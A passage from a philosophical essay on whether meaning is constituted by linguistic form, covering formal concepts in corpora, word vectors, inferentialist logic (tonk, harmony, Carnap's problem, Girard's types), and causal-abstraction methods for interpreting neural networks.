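Adding the context "the _ purrs", which "cat" fits and "dog" does not, reduces the closure of {cat} to {cat} alone and so creates a fifth concept. The two words now differ, but the closure of {dog} is still {cat, dog}, because "cat" fits every context that "dog" fits. No concept contains "dog" without "cat", though adding "the _ barks" would create one. "Runs" and "sleeps" remain indistinguishable.

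If "purrs" is also added as a fifth word, the contexts "the cat _" and "a dog _" are no longer equivalent, because "purrs" fits only the first. The words that fit "the cat _" now form their own concept, {runs, sleeps, purrs}, which is wider than {runs, sleeps}. In general, formal concepts form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two concepts have a smallest concept above them and a largest one below them. Logicians apply the same operation to programs, using other programs as the contexts.

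Unlike the earlier contexts, "the _ purrs" distinguishes "cat" from "dog", because cats purr and dogs do not. "The dog purrs" is still grammatical, so if R meant only "the result is grammatical", both words would fit the new context and remain indistinguishable.

### Letters and words in large corpora

Bradley, Gastaldi and Terilla applied these ideas to real text in *The Structure of Meaning in Language* (2024). They began with the 40 most frequent characters in the English Wikipedia of March 2022, leaving out most punctuation. These were the letters, the digits, é and three signs, and they make up more than 99.7% of the text. A character's context was the pair of characters on either side of it. For each character, they calculated how often each pair surrounds it. For example, about 38% of the occurrences of h are between t and e, as in "the", and about 0.4% are between p and o, as in "phone".

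They then used *singular value decomposition*, a standard technique for finding the main ways the rows of a table differ. A singular vector describes each of these differences by giving every character a score. The first vector separates digits from letters, the second separates vowels from everything else, the third picks out the special characters, and the rest add little.

Formal concepts need a yes or no for each context, so Bradley and colleagues also replaced every frequency above a cutoff with 1 and the rest with 0. Their example of a cutoff for characters is 0.001. At that cutoff, the contexts in "the" and "phone" count equally for h, although the first is about a hundred times as common. At a cutoff of 0.01, the context in "phone" would not count. A label in their 2023 preprint gives the cutoff as about 0.0316, the square root of 0.001. They had taken square roots of the frequencies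 before finding the singular vectors, so the two numbers may describe the same cutoff.

The concepts that contain the letter a include {a, e, i, o}, {a, o, u}, and {a, y}. Those that contain 3 include {2, 3, 4, 5}. These classes are about form, since a vowel has no meaning of its own.

Bradley and colleagues repeated the procedure with the 1,000 most frequent words in the British National Corpus, using the words on either side as contexts. They report that the ten leading singular vectors separate categories such as nouns, adjectives, and past and present verbs, and also pick out numbers, places and countries. One of the vectors has "difficult", "hard", "easy" and "necessary" at one end and "gave", "started", "saw" and "took" at the other. Another has "Europe", "Scotland", "England" and "France" at one end, but its other end is a mixture of "want", "needs", "army" and "could".

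With a cutoff of 0.01, the word "France" belongs to the concepts {Britain, France} and {England, France, London}, among others. "Could" belongs to {can, could, may, might, must, should, will, would}, which grammar books class as modal verbs. It also belongs to {ca, could, did, wo}, words that can come before "n't", because the corpus splits "can't" into "ca" and "n't", and "won't" into "wo" and "n't".

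This is a demonstration more than a test, because Bradley and colleagues chose which words to display, showed only the concepts with enough contexts, and did not measure how well the classes match independent judgments of meaning. Still, some classes of meaning, such as numbers and countries, can clearly be recovered from words' neighbours alone.

### Word vectors from a table of neighbours

The word2vec program, released in 2013, had already produced vectors with similar properties. Subtracting the vector for "Germany" from the one for "Berlin" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "France" from "Paris". At first this looked like a surprising ability of neural networks. But in 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved that one version of word2vec implicitly factorizes a table of how strongly words are associated with their neighbours. In other words, it approximates a very large table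 by multiplying two much narrower ones:

$$v_w \cdot u_c \approx \log \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} - \log k$$

Here v is the vector for a word w, and u is the vector for a neighbouring word c. The fraction is how often the two words occur together divided by how often they would by chance, and k is the number of random neighbours that training contrasts with each real one. In 2015 Levy, Goldberg and Ido Dagan obtained comparable results using such tables directly. The interesting properties therefore come largely from the statistics of the text rather than from anything special about the network. Current language models compute a different vector for a word in each context, and Gastaldi and Pellissier note that these models would need a new analysis.

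Gastaldi argues that word vectors undermine the division between syntax and semantics. The same vector for "house" captures both a grammatical relation ("house" is to "houses" as "foot" is to "feet") and a semantic one ("house" is to "farmhouse" as "city" is to "countryside"), although training never distinguished grammar from meaning. Vectors based on narrow, one-sided contexts do better on grammatical tasks, while those based on wide, symmetrical contexts do better on tasks about meaning. Gastaldi considers this evidence that syntax and semantics lie on a continuum. But one would expect the same pattern if grammar and meaning influenced word choice separately, with grammar acting mainly on nearby words.

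### From recovery to inseparability

Bradley and colleagues say their mathematics supports the idea that meaning is inseparable from the formal patterns in text. They are replying to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's view that a system trained only on text has no access to meaning. If that view implies that text contains no information about meaning, the two corpora are good evidence against it. But it does not follow that meaning is inseparable from those patterns, which is a much stronger claim.

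The language of Tom, Sam and Ann provides a counterexample. Suppose people write down only its true simple sentences. "Sam" fits the contexts "_ is a boy" and "_ likes Ann", and the names that fit both are "Tom" and "Sam", so closure recovers the class of boys from text alone. Yet the language's names and grammar came first, and a separate mapping gave them their meanings, just as the interpretation view describes. If different people had liked Ann, closure would have given different classes with the same grammar. Under the permuted interpretation, in which "Tom" refers to Sam and "Sam" to Ann, the same sentences are true, so closure gives the same classes.

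The interpretation view therefore predicts that classes of meaning can be recovered from text, as long as people mostly write sensible things. Meaning can shape usage from outside language, as when differences between cats and dogs affect how people use "cat" and "dog". Gastaldi quotes Thomas Landauer, a psychologist who worked on an earlier kind of word vector. Landauer conceded that some words must be mapped to perceptual experience, but thought that once a culture has established these mappings, people can learn most of the rest from language. Gastaldi goes further, concluding that "the only empirical source of meaning is language itself". This confuses where a learner can find out what words mean with what gives them their meanings.

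The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) distinguishes a *semantic* theory, which states what expressions mean, from a *metasemantic* theory, which states which facts give them those meanings. Contexts could be merely evidence for a semantic theory, or they could be the facts that give expressions their meanings. Only the second would support the constitution view, and success in recovering classes is compatible with both.

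*An enriched category theory of language* (2021) takes a bolder approach and identifies the meaning of a text with its potential to occur in all its different contexts. Formally, a text's meaning is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each longer text that could extend it. This makes form and meaning inseparable by definition, but it also means that no two words can have exactly the same meaning, because texts that extend "film" contain "film" and texts that extend "movie" contain "movie". This is rather like Westerståhl's trick of making each expression part of its own meaning. Contexts with a gap in place of the word avoid this problem.

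Identifying meaning with contexts also has the odd consequence that new facts about dogs could change what "dog" means. If a new breed of dog started to purr, people would write "the dog purrs", and "dog" would fit a new context. It seems more natural to say that people had learned something about dogs than that the word had changed its meaning. A defender could reply that only some contexts matter to meaning, but would then have to say which ones without simply appealing to what the words mean.

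The constitution view is more convincing for grammatical contrasts. Nothing in the world corresponds to "is" or "are" in the way that cats correspond to "cat", and it is hard to explain the difference between the two words without mentioning how they combine with others. Bradley and colleagues illustrate the commutation test with such a case, in which replacing "it" with "they" requires replacing "is" with "are", but replacing "it" with "she" does not. However, this compares words with other words, whereas Hjelmslev's test compares expressions with contents. By his test, "it" and "she" are separate units because the content changes, whether or not the verb does.

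The same difference affects formal concepts. Each one pairs words with contexts, but both belong to the expression plane. Gastaldi and Pellissier acknowledge that structuralists, the followers of Saussure and Hjelmslev, use two planes because one may not be enough to determine all the relevant properties of the units. The Wikipedia and British National Corpus results therefore pose a problem for the constitution view, because the more a computer can find out about linguistic form from text alone, the less reason there is to think that identifying form requires meaning.

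A defender can reply that meaning had already helped shape the characters before the computer received the text. English spelling has different letters for the sounds s and z, which distinguish words, but uses the same letter for the slightly different k sounds in "key" and "koala", which do not. *On the Preparation of a Text* observes that alphabets have followed this principle, however vaguely, since their invention. So the 40 characters that Bradley and colleagues started with were partly the result of an informal commutation test. This helps explain where letters came from, but someone who knows no English can still sort printed letters by shape, so meaning need not be what makes a printed z a z today.

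The words in the corpus are a harder case for the interpretation view. The shape of "won't" does not show that it should be split into "wo" and "n't". Linguists split it there because "n't" means "not" and also occurs in "can't" and "didn't". Many language models use a tokeniser that builds its units by repeatedly joining the symbols that most often occur side by side. This procedure does not use meaning, but it often divides words where linguists would not.

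## How rules of inference and interaction could fix meaning

A word's contexts show which words appear near it, but not what follows from the sentences that contain it. "And" and "or" can appear in most of the same places, yet "Tom is a boy and Ann is late" entails that Ann is late, while the same sentence with "or" does not. Inferentialists hold that rules of inference give expressions their meanings. This idea is easiest to test in logic, because logicians can state all the rules for a word such as "and".

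### Introductions as definitions

In the 1930s the German logician Gerhard Gentzen devised natural deduction, a system in which the rules for each logical word come in pairs. An introduction rule lets one infer a sentence formed with the word, and an elimination rule lets one infer something from such a sentence.

| Word | Introduction | Elimination |
|---|---|---|
| and | from A and B together, infer "A and B" | from "A and B", infer A, or infer B |
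| or | from A alone, or from B alone, infer "A or B" | from "A or B", infer anything that follows from A and also follows from B |
| if | if assuming A leads to B, drop the assumption and infer "if A, then B" | from A and "if A, then B", infer B |

Gentzen remarked that a symbol's introduction rules are, as it were, its "definitions", and that its elimination rules are only consequences of these definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics* points out that one cannot literally deduce the elimination rules from the introduction rules, so the introduction rules must justify them in some other way.

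The elimination rule for "and" is easy to justify, because it yields only what the introduction rule required. Anyone who has used the introduction rule to infer "A and B" must already have derived both A and B, so using the elimination rule to infer A is a detour. The same is true of "if". Someone who has introduced "if A, then B" has a derivation of B from the assumption A. If they also have a derivation of A, they can put it in place of that assumption and derive B without the elimination rule. In 1965 the Swedish logician Dag Prawitz showed how to remove all such detours from a derivation.

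Tarski's clause for "and" contains the word "and", and some critics object that this makes his explanation circular. Abrusci and Pistone, in *On Transcendental Syntax*, extend the objection to rules. Anyone who argues that the elimination rule for "if" preserves truth will use that rule in the argument. The philosopher Carlo Cellucci showed that a bad rule, such as the one that leads from A and "if B, then A" to B, can support itself in the same way. But Cellucci gave two such arguments, one about truth and one about rules of proof, so inferentialists face this circularity too.

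Natural deduction starts from formulas already defined, so one can still hold that syntax comes first. In the type theory of the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf, the rules for what counts as a sentence belong to the same system as the rules of proof. To form "if A, then B", one needs to know only that B is a sentence provided that there is a proof of A. For example, if A is "n is not zero" and B is "1/n is positive", then B is a sentence only given a proof of A, because nothing counts as 1/n when n is zero. One therefore cannot list all the sentences first and then ask which of them have proofs. If proofs give sentences their meanings, form and meaning arise together in this theory, although a computer can still apply both kinds of rule without understanding them.

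### Tonk

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior invented a word to show that rules alone cannot give a word a meaning. From any sentence A one may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" one may infer B. In the language of Tom, Sam and Ann, these rules lead from a truth to a falsehood:

1. Tom is a boy.
2. Tom is a boy tonk Ann is a boy (by the introduction rule).
3. Ann is a boy (by the elimination rule).

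In a language with "tonk", one can derive any sentence from any other. Prior concluded that a word must already have a meaning before anyone can say which rules are right for it.

On the interpretation view, "tonk" is defective because no interpretation makes both of its rules sound. If A is true and B is false, the introduction rule preserves truth only if "A tonk B" is true, and the elimination rule preserves truth only if it is false. Inferentialists need to explain the defect without relying on truth.

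In 1962, the American logician Nuel Belnap required any new word added to a language to be *conservative*, meaning that it must not allow any new inference between sentences that do not contain it. "Tonk" fails because it leads from "Tom is a boy" to "Ann is a boy", and neither sentence contains "tonk". "And" passes because any inference that takes a detour through it can also be drawn without the detour.

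Whether a word passes Belnap's test depends on what the language already contained. The formula ((A → B) → A) → A contains no logical word except "if", but Gentzen's rules for "if" are not enough to prove it. Adding the usual classical rules for "not" makes it provable, so the test makes classical negation a suspect addition to a language that has only "if". A classical logician could reply that the rules for "if" were incomplete, but the test does not settle which word's rules are at fault.

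The British philosopher Michael Dummett instead compared a word's rules with each other. The rules are in *harmony* if the elimination rules let one infer exactly what the introduction rules justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "tonk" combines an introduction rule for "or" with an elimination rule for "and". A derivation of B that passes through "A tonk B" contains a derivation of A but may contain no other derivation of B, so the step is not a removable detour.

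Harmony tends to support intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "p or not p" as a general law. If "A or B" can be proved only from A or from B, a proof of "p or not p" must contain a proof of p or of "not p", and for most sentences logic provides neither. Classical logicians need a further rule, such as inferring A when "not A" leads to a contradiction, and this rule does not fit the pattern of introductions and eliminations.

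### Inferential roles outside logic

In the 1950s the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars applied the idea to ordinary words. From "Oslo is north of Rome" people infer "Rome is south of Oslo". Sellars thought that this inference is good without an unstated premise about north and south, and that being ready to make it is part of understanding the two words. He also included moves from perception into language, such as saying "That's red" on seeing a tomato, and moves from language into action.

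Robert Brandom, who coined the term "inferentialism", describes these moves as part of a social practice. People who make an assertion commit themselves to what follows from it, and others may ask what entitles them to it. A parrot can learn to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. But it does not treat "That's red" as a reason to say "That's coloured" or as a reason not to say "That's green", so for Brandom the parrot's words lack the content they have for us.

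Some ordinary words behave rather like "tonk". Dummett's example was "Boche", an old insult for Germans. People who used it would infer "He is a Boche" from "He is German", and "He is cruel" from "He is a Boche". Without the word, they had no rule leading from "German" to "cruel". But Brandom points out that legitimate words also allow new inferences. The word "temperature" connects the height of mercury in a tube with whether a pond will freeze. Brandom concludes that outside logic we should ask whether an inference is good, not whether it is new. This is sensible, but the inference from "German" to "cruel" is bad because being German does not make someone cruel. A defender of the interpretation view can say that facts about the world determine which rules are acceptable here, as Prior's argument suggests.

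### Carnap's problem

In 1943 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap found that even the complete rules of classical logic do not fix the usual meanings of its words, which come from truth tables. "Not A" is true exactly when A is false, and "A or B" is false exactly when both parts are false. A *valuation* is any assignment of true or false to every sentence, whether or not it follows the tables. A valuation is compatible with the rules if no derivation leads from sentences it makes true to one it makes false.

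The rules for "and" fix its usual truth table. If a compatible valuation makes "A and B" true, it must also make both A and B true, or the elimination rules would lead from a truth to a falsehood. If it makes both A and B true, the introduction rule requires "A and B" to be true as well.

Theorems are the sentences one can derive without premises, and one valuation makes exactly these sentences true. This valuation is compatible with the rules because anything that follows from theorems is itself a theorem. Let p be a simple sentence, such as "Tom is a boy".

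| Sentence | Theorem? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | no | false |
| not p | no | false |
| p or p | no | false |
| p or not p | yes | true |
| p and not p | no | false |
| not (p and not p) | yes | true |

The sentence "p or not p" is true although both "p" and "not p" are false. No truth table for "or" allows this, because "p or p" also has two false parts, and it is false. "Not" has no truth table either, because "p" and "p and not p" are both false, but "not p" is false while "not (p and not p)" is true.

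The valuation that makes every sentence true is compatible as well, since no derivation can then lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Carnap proved that any other compatible valuation that violates the truth tables makes some sentence and its negation both false.

Soundness and completeness do not exclude these valuations. The standard valuations already give a counterexample to every inference the rules do not allow, so adding the others does not change what follows from what. Carnap's result concerns the logical words, whereas Putnam's permutations changed what names and predicates refer to but kept Tarski's clauses for the logical words.

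"Every" has a similar problem. Suppose "everyone" covers only Tom and Sam, although Ann is also in the domain. "Everyone is a boy" is then true. If the language has a name for Ann, the rule that leads from this sentence to "Ann is a boy" excludes that reading, because the conclusion is false. But not everything has a name, so the American philosopher Vann McGee requires the rules to remain valid whatever names people add to the language.

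Carnap's result need not trouble inferentialists who do not identify meanings with truth conditions, since the problematic valuation is simply what one gets by taking "true" to mean "derivable". But many inferentialists want the rules for "or" to explain why "A or B" is true when it is, and for them the result shows a serious gap in their account.

### Several conclusions, and denial

Carnap's own remedy was to let an inference have several conclusions. Such an inference is valid if at least one conclusion is true whenever all the premises are true. In classical logic, one may infer the two conclusions p and "not p" from no premises. The valuation that makes only theorems true makes both conclusions false, so it is no longer compatible with the rules. One may also infer an empty list of conclusions from the premises p and "not p". This excludes the valuation that makes everything true, since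 an empty list contains no true conclusion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that classical logic fits such rules very well, but doubts that people reason towards several conclusions at once. The American logician Alonzo Church made a more damaging objection in his review of Carnap's book, where he called the device a concealed use of semantics. To read a list of conclusions as "at least one of these is true", you must already understand "or", one of the words the rules should explain.

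The British philosophers Timothy Smiley and Ian Rumfitt kept single conclusions but added rules for *denial*. Asserting A is correct if A is true, and denying A is correct if A is false. The rules must lead from correct acts to correct acts. One rule leads from denying p and denying "not p" to denying "p or not p". If only theorems are true, the first two denials are correct but the third is not, so the rule excludes this valuation. Another rule leads from asserting p to denying "not p". It excludes the valuation on which everything is true, because the denial would then be incorrect. *Speech Acts, Categoricity, and the Meanings of Logical Connectives* (Hjortland 2014) extends the method to logics with any finite number of truth values by using more than two kinds of speech act.

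Critics suspect that denial is the same thing as negation. They can also imagine an assignment on which every assertion and every denial is correct, which would bring the problem back. Defenders reply that denial is an act, not a symbol that needs interpreting, and that an act of denial, unlike "not A", cannot be part of a longer sentence. They add that treating the assertion and the denial of the same sentence as both correct would misdescribe the practice of asserting and denying. This reply resembles Lewis's about causation and is about as convincing, but it assumes that assertion and denial conflict.

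Denis Bonnay and Dag Westerståhl address the problem by assuming that at least one sentence is false and that the truth value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts, as Montague's condition requires. If p and "not p" are both false, "p or not p" must have the same value as "p or p". But the rules make "p or not p" true and "p or p" false, so p and "not p" cannot both be false. This approach works for "and", "or", "not" and "if", but only because it restricts what can count as an interpretation before applying the rules.

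### Types from interaction

The French logician Jean-Yves Girard, who introduced linear logic in 1987, begins with conflict instead of adding it later. In *On the meaning of logical rules I*, Girard (1998) mocks Tarski's truth clauses with an invented connective called "Broccoli". The sentence "A Broccoli B" is true when "A is true Broccoli B is true", which works only if we already understand Broccoli. He proposes looking for the meaning of logical rules in the rules themselves.

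On the usual picture, a proof of A is a finite string of symbols and a counterexample to A is a structure, which may be infinite, so the two are too different to interact. Girard treats attempts to prove A and attempts to refute it as strategies for two players in the same game, and negation as the exchange of the players. Because both sides are then the same kind of thing, he calls the opposition between syntax and semantics an obsolete legacy of the nineteenth century. Abrusci and Pistone explain that in linear logic the tests for a proof of A are derivations of the negation of A, in a system with an extra rule that allows any conclusion to be drawn immediately. These tests take the place of the structures in an ordinary completeness theorem.

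Girard later developed this into a programme called transcendental syntax. As Eng (2022), in *A gentle introduction to Girard’s Transcendental Syntax for the linear logician*, explains, it begins with programs that have no types and no logical meaning. One then chooses a relation ⊥ that holds between two programs when they interact successfully, for example when running them together eventually stops. The *orthogonal* of a set A contains the programs that succeed with every member of A:

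$$A^{\perp} = \{t : t \perp a \text{ for every } a \in A\}$$

A type is a set that equals its double orthogonal, A = A^⊥⊥. Taking the double orthogonal is the same closure operation as going from words to contexts and back, except that it tests programs against other programs. Girard compares this to defining a DVD player by the discs it can play, and a disc by the players that can play it.

A small case shows how formulas can emerge from such tests. In *Transcendental syntax iv*, Girard (2022) represents simple proofs and their tests as ways of dividing numbers into groups. Three numbers can be divided in five ways. In 1/2/3 they are all separate, in 123 they are all together, and 1/23, 2/13 and 3/12 each separate one number from the other two.

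The interaction between two divisions can be drawn with a dot for every group in each division and, for each number, a line between the two groups that contain it. The interaction succeeds if the drawing is in one piece and has no loops. With 1/23 and 2/13, the three lines form a single chain through all four groups, so the interaction succeeds. With two copies of 1/23, the lines for 2 and 3 join the same two groups and make a loop, so it fails.

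| | 1/2/3 | 1/23 | 2/13 | 3/12 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2/3 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 1/23 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 2/13 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3/12 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| 123 | yes | no | no | no | no |

1. Start with the set {3/12}. The divisions that succeed with it are 1/23 and 2/13.
2. Only 3/12 succeeds with both of these. So {3/12} equals its double orthogonal and is a type, and {1/23, 2/13} is a type as well.
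3. Start instead with {1/23, 123}. No division succeeds with both, and every division trivially succeeds with all the members of an empty set. The double orthogonal is therefore all five divisions, and the original set is not a type.

Girard does not count the empty set or the set of all divisions. The remaining eight types are the five single divisions and the three pairs formed from 1/23, 2/13 and 3/12.

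Linear logic has a connective ⊗, which is a form of "and", and a connective ⅋, which is closer to "or". Ignoring order and unnecessary brackets, there are eight ways to join three sentences p, q and r with them, and each corresponds to one of the eight types. For example, {3/12} is the type of (p ⅋ q) ⊗ r, and {1/23, 2/13} is the type of (p ⊗ q) ⅋ r. These two types are orthogonal to each other, just as negation exchanges ⊗ and ⅋. One can find the types from the table without writing any formulas.

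Since every type has members, Girard needs a further condition to distinguish real proofs from attempts. In simple cases, there must be at least half as many groups as items. The only member of the type of p ⅋ q ⅋ r is 123, which has one group for three items, so this formula is not true. If we add a fourth sentence s, the type of (p ⅋ q ⅋ r) ⊗ s includes the division 123/4, which has two groups for four items, so this formula is true. Girard concludes that a conjunction can be true when one of its parts is not, and thinks this refutes Tarski. A follower of Tarski can reply that ⊗ is then not the ordinary "and", or that Girard's condition does not define truth, and the example does not seem to rule out either reply.

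### Structures made out of syntax

Girard also argued in 1998 that everything is already in the syntax, including the structures that logicians use to interpret it. The usual proof of the completeness theorem gives this some support. If no derivation leads from the premises Γ to φ, the proof must include a way to construct a structure in which Γ is true and φ is false. The American logician Leon Henkin showed in 1949 how to build one from the language's own expressions.

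1. Add "not φ" to Γ. The result is consistent, because a contradiction would provide a derivation of φ.
2. Go through all the sentences of the language and add each one that leaves the set consistent. After adding a sentence such as "something is red", also add "c is red", where c is a new name. For every sentence, the final set contains either that sentence or its negation.
3. Take the names themselves as the objects of the domain, counting two names as one object if the set contains a sentence that equates them.
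4. Let each predicate apply to the names that the set pairs it with. If the set contains "Tom likes Ann", then "likes" relates the word "Tom" to the word "Ann".
5. Check, from the shortest sentences to the longest, that a sentence is true in this structure exactly when it belongs to the set.

A defender of the constitution view can point out that the rules and expressions were enough to give the language something to be about, without any objects from outside it. A defender of the interpretation view can answer that the result is still an interpretation. It has a domain, a function from names to objects, and Tarski's clauses for truth, and the objects happen to be names. The second description seems better, because in this structure "Tom" refers to a word, and people who say that Tom is a boy are not talking about a word.

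The construction also shows where the usual meanings of "or" and "not" come from. Skipping step 2 and keeping only the theorems would give Carnap's valuation, in which p and "not p" are both false. The truth tables hold in Henkin's structure because step 2 decides every sentence, including the many that the rules of inference leave undecided.

Girard is suspicious of completeness. If each sentence is interpreted as the set of hypotheses from which it follows, the resulting structure fits the logic perfectly. But this also works for the logic of Broccoli, which has an axiom he chose because it was pointless. So building a structure out of syntax cannot show that the syntax makes sense. Girard is more impressed when a simple class of structures obeys the rules without having been designed to fit them. That test requires something independent of the rules, so it suits the interpretation view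 better than his slogan does.

### Words that test other words

Gastaldi and Pellissier suggest that classes of words are types in Girard's sense, and illustrate this with "she must know". For each position, they found the most frequent words in Google Books when the other two words stay the same. This gave seven pronouns like "she", ten words like "must" and ten that can follow "she must", including "be", "get", "also" and "not". They counted all 700 combinations as successful. In these combinations, the words that can come before "may", "might" and "must" are the seven pronouns, and the words that can come after all seven pronouns are the whole middle class, including "could", "did" and "will". So the double orthogonal of {may, might, must} is the whole middle class.

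This illustrates the definition but isn't a discovery, because once every combination counts as successful, any one of the ten middle words would have led to the same class. Some of the combinations, such as "he did be", are not good English. Gastaldi and Pellissier describe their proposal as mainly speculative, and they know that their last class mixes verbs with adverbs. To separate the two, they look at further contexts, such as the words that follow "she must also".

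The method is more useful when types combine. If Aux is a type of auxiliary verbs and Verb a type of verbs, "must know" has the type Aux ⊗ Verb. "She" then has the type of expressions that form a sentence when they come before an expression of type Aux ⊗ Verb. Montague's theory also lets one expression act on another, but its functions are supplied by the interpretation, while in this method they come from which expressions combine successfully.

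### Where the standard of success comes from

All these types depend on the relation ⊥, which Eng calls the subjective side of logic because different choices of ⊥ lead to different results. In the three-number example, suppose the drawing may fall into separate pieces as long as it has no loops. Then 1/2/3 succeeds with every division, including itself. There are again eight types, but 1/2/3 belongs to all of them. This choice of ⊥ corresponds to a version of linear logic with an extra rule, called mix, for putting unrelated proofs side by side.

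Neither relation is defined in terms of meaning, and a computer can check a drawing for loops. But logicians adopted the stricter relation because it picks out the correct proofs of linear logic, which already existed. Eng describes the programme as a sort of reverse engineering. Meaning can therefore guide the choice of a relation without being part of its definition, as it guided Marcolli and colleagues' decision to keep traces in their syntax.

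If that is all, the interpretation view can accept the whole construction. The programs are syntax specified without meaning, and the types are sets that a mapping assigns to formulas. A defender of the constitution view can reply that a formula is the formula it is because it has these tests, so there is no separate formula to interpret. This reply is plausible for formulas but not for programs, because their symbols and the rules for matching them have to exist before any test can begin.

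The construction also needs a language that already has meaning. Girard acknowledges that most types require infinitely many tests, which nobody can carry out. One therefore has to prove in ordinary mathematics that a program belongs to such a type, and he relies on set theory for this. Tarski also relied on a metalanguage that people already understood.

Successful interaction between words is harder to define without using meaning. Gastaldi and Pellissier admit that there is no single natural definition, and suggest that two expressions interact successfully if they occur together significantly often in relevant contexts. By that standard, "dog" and "purrs" may fail because of facts about dogs. One could instead ask speakers which combinations make sense, but they would use their knowledge of what the words mean. This would not be a problem for Brandom, since on his account the rules of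 a language include standards of correctness that people hold each other to. But someone who starts from those standards cannot also claim to have built meaning out of meaningless interactions.

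## Whether an algorithm found in a network is there or is read into it

Girard's types depended on a prior choice of what counts as a successful interaction. Researchers who look for algorithms inside neural networks must similarly choose which ways of matching a network to an algorithm are acceptable. An algorithm's variables have meanings people understand, such as "the first two shapes are the same", but a network has only activations, so a match between the two serves as an interpretation. That interpretation can be too loosely constrained, which is the problem Newman found in claims about structure.

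### A network that compares two pairs

In a task from psychology, a person or an animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in one respect, namely that both pairs match or neither does. Two squares and two circles count as alike, and so do a square with a circle and a star with a triangle. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this, but pigeons have not. One algorithm for the task has three steps:

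1. Set B₁ to 1 if the first two objects are the same, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set B₂ to 1 if the last two objects are the same, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and "no" otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small neural network for the task. Let each of the four objects, x₁ to x₄, be 0 or 1. The first layer has four units, which compute

$$\max(0, x_1-x_2),\quad \max(0, x_2-x_1),\quad \max(0, x_3-x_4),\quad \max(0, x_4-x_3)$$

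The first two units add up to a, the size of the difference between the first two objects, and the other two add up to b, the same for the last two. The second layer computes max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), a and b. The output unit combines these into

$$y = \max(0,\ |a-b| - 0.99\,(a+b))$$

An output of 0 means "yes", and anything larger means "no".

| First pair | Last pair | a | b | Before the final maximum | y | Answer |
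|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

The minus sign before 0.99 is essential because a plus sign would make the last row 1.98 and the answer "no". *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which contains a larger version of this network, also subtracts these terms. If the objects are always 0 or 1, |a − b| alone would be enough. The subtraction helps with other numbers. For example, if a is 1 and b is 2, neither pair matches but |a − b| is 1, and subtracting 0.99 × 3 brings the total below 0.

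The network gives the same answers as the algorithm but might reach them differently. One hypothesis is that the first two units together serve as B₁, which is 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. An *interchange intervention* tests this by copying part of one run into another.

1. Run the network on a base input, (0, 0, 1, 0). The first pair matches and the last pair does not, so the answer is "no".
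2. Run it on a source input, (1, 0, 1, 1). The first two units now have the values 1 and 0.
3. Copy those two values into the base run and let the rest of the network continue. Both a and b are now 1, so the answer changes to "yes".
4. Do the same with the algorithm. The source gives B₁ the value 0, and B₂ is 0 in the base run. They are equal, so the answer is "yes" here too.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source for B₁, 256 for B₂, and 4,096 for both together if each gets its own source. The network's answer matches the algorithm's every time, so its accuracy is 100%.

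### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

The general relation behind this test is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network L if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. This condition has the same form as Montague's, with interventions in place of grammatical operations.

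The translation discards some detail. In the example, the first two units can have the values (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which object is larger, and both count as B₁ = 0. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) distinguishes grouping states by their effects on what comes next from grouping them by how they respond to what came before. Causal abstraction in its usual form groups them by their effects, so whether two patterns are occurrences of the same value depends on how the rest of the network responds to them.

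Networks that learn from data rarely have separate units for each variable. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a simple network that computes "and" for two inputs, which it stores in two units after rotating them by 20 degrees. For the inputs 1 and 0, the units contain about 0.94 and −0.34. Changing the first unit would alter both stored inputs. To change only the first input, one can rotate the activations back, replace the first coordinate and rotate them forward again. An invertible recoding of this kind is called an *alignment map*, usually written φ. To intervene, one encodes the activations with φ, replaces some of the encoded values and decodes the result with φ⁻¹.

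*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for learning maps between an algorithm's variables and a network's representations. The method gradually adjusts a rotation of those representations until the network's answers after interventions match the algorithm's. It found perfect alignments for a trained network that compares pairs, although a search over groups of whole neurons had failed. But a variable can align perfectly and still be a poor description of what a network stores. The method also found a perfect alignment for a network that judges whether one word entails another, yet the supposed representation of entailment could be split into representations of the individual words.

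### A step that exists only in the recoding

Other invertible maps can do more than a rotation, which seems harmless. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the task. One component, D₁, checks whether the first two objects are the same. Another, D₂, computes the complete answer from all four objects, and the output copies it. Nothing else in the circuit uses D₁, and no component checks the last two objects separately.

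We can recode the circuit by renaming D₁ as B₁ and setting B₂ to 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and to 0 otherwise.

| First pair | Last pair | D₁ | D₂ (the answer) | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| different | same | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | different | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B₂ is 1 exactly when the last two objects match, and the answer is "yes" exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal. The recoding is invertible because B₁ and B₂ together determine D₂. The three-step algorithm is therefore a causal abstraction of the recoded circuit and passes every interchange intervention.

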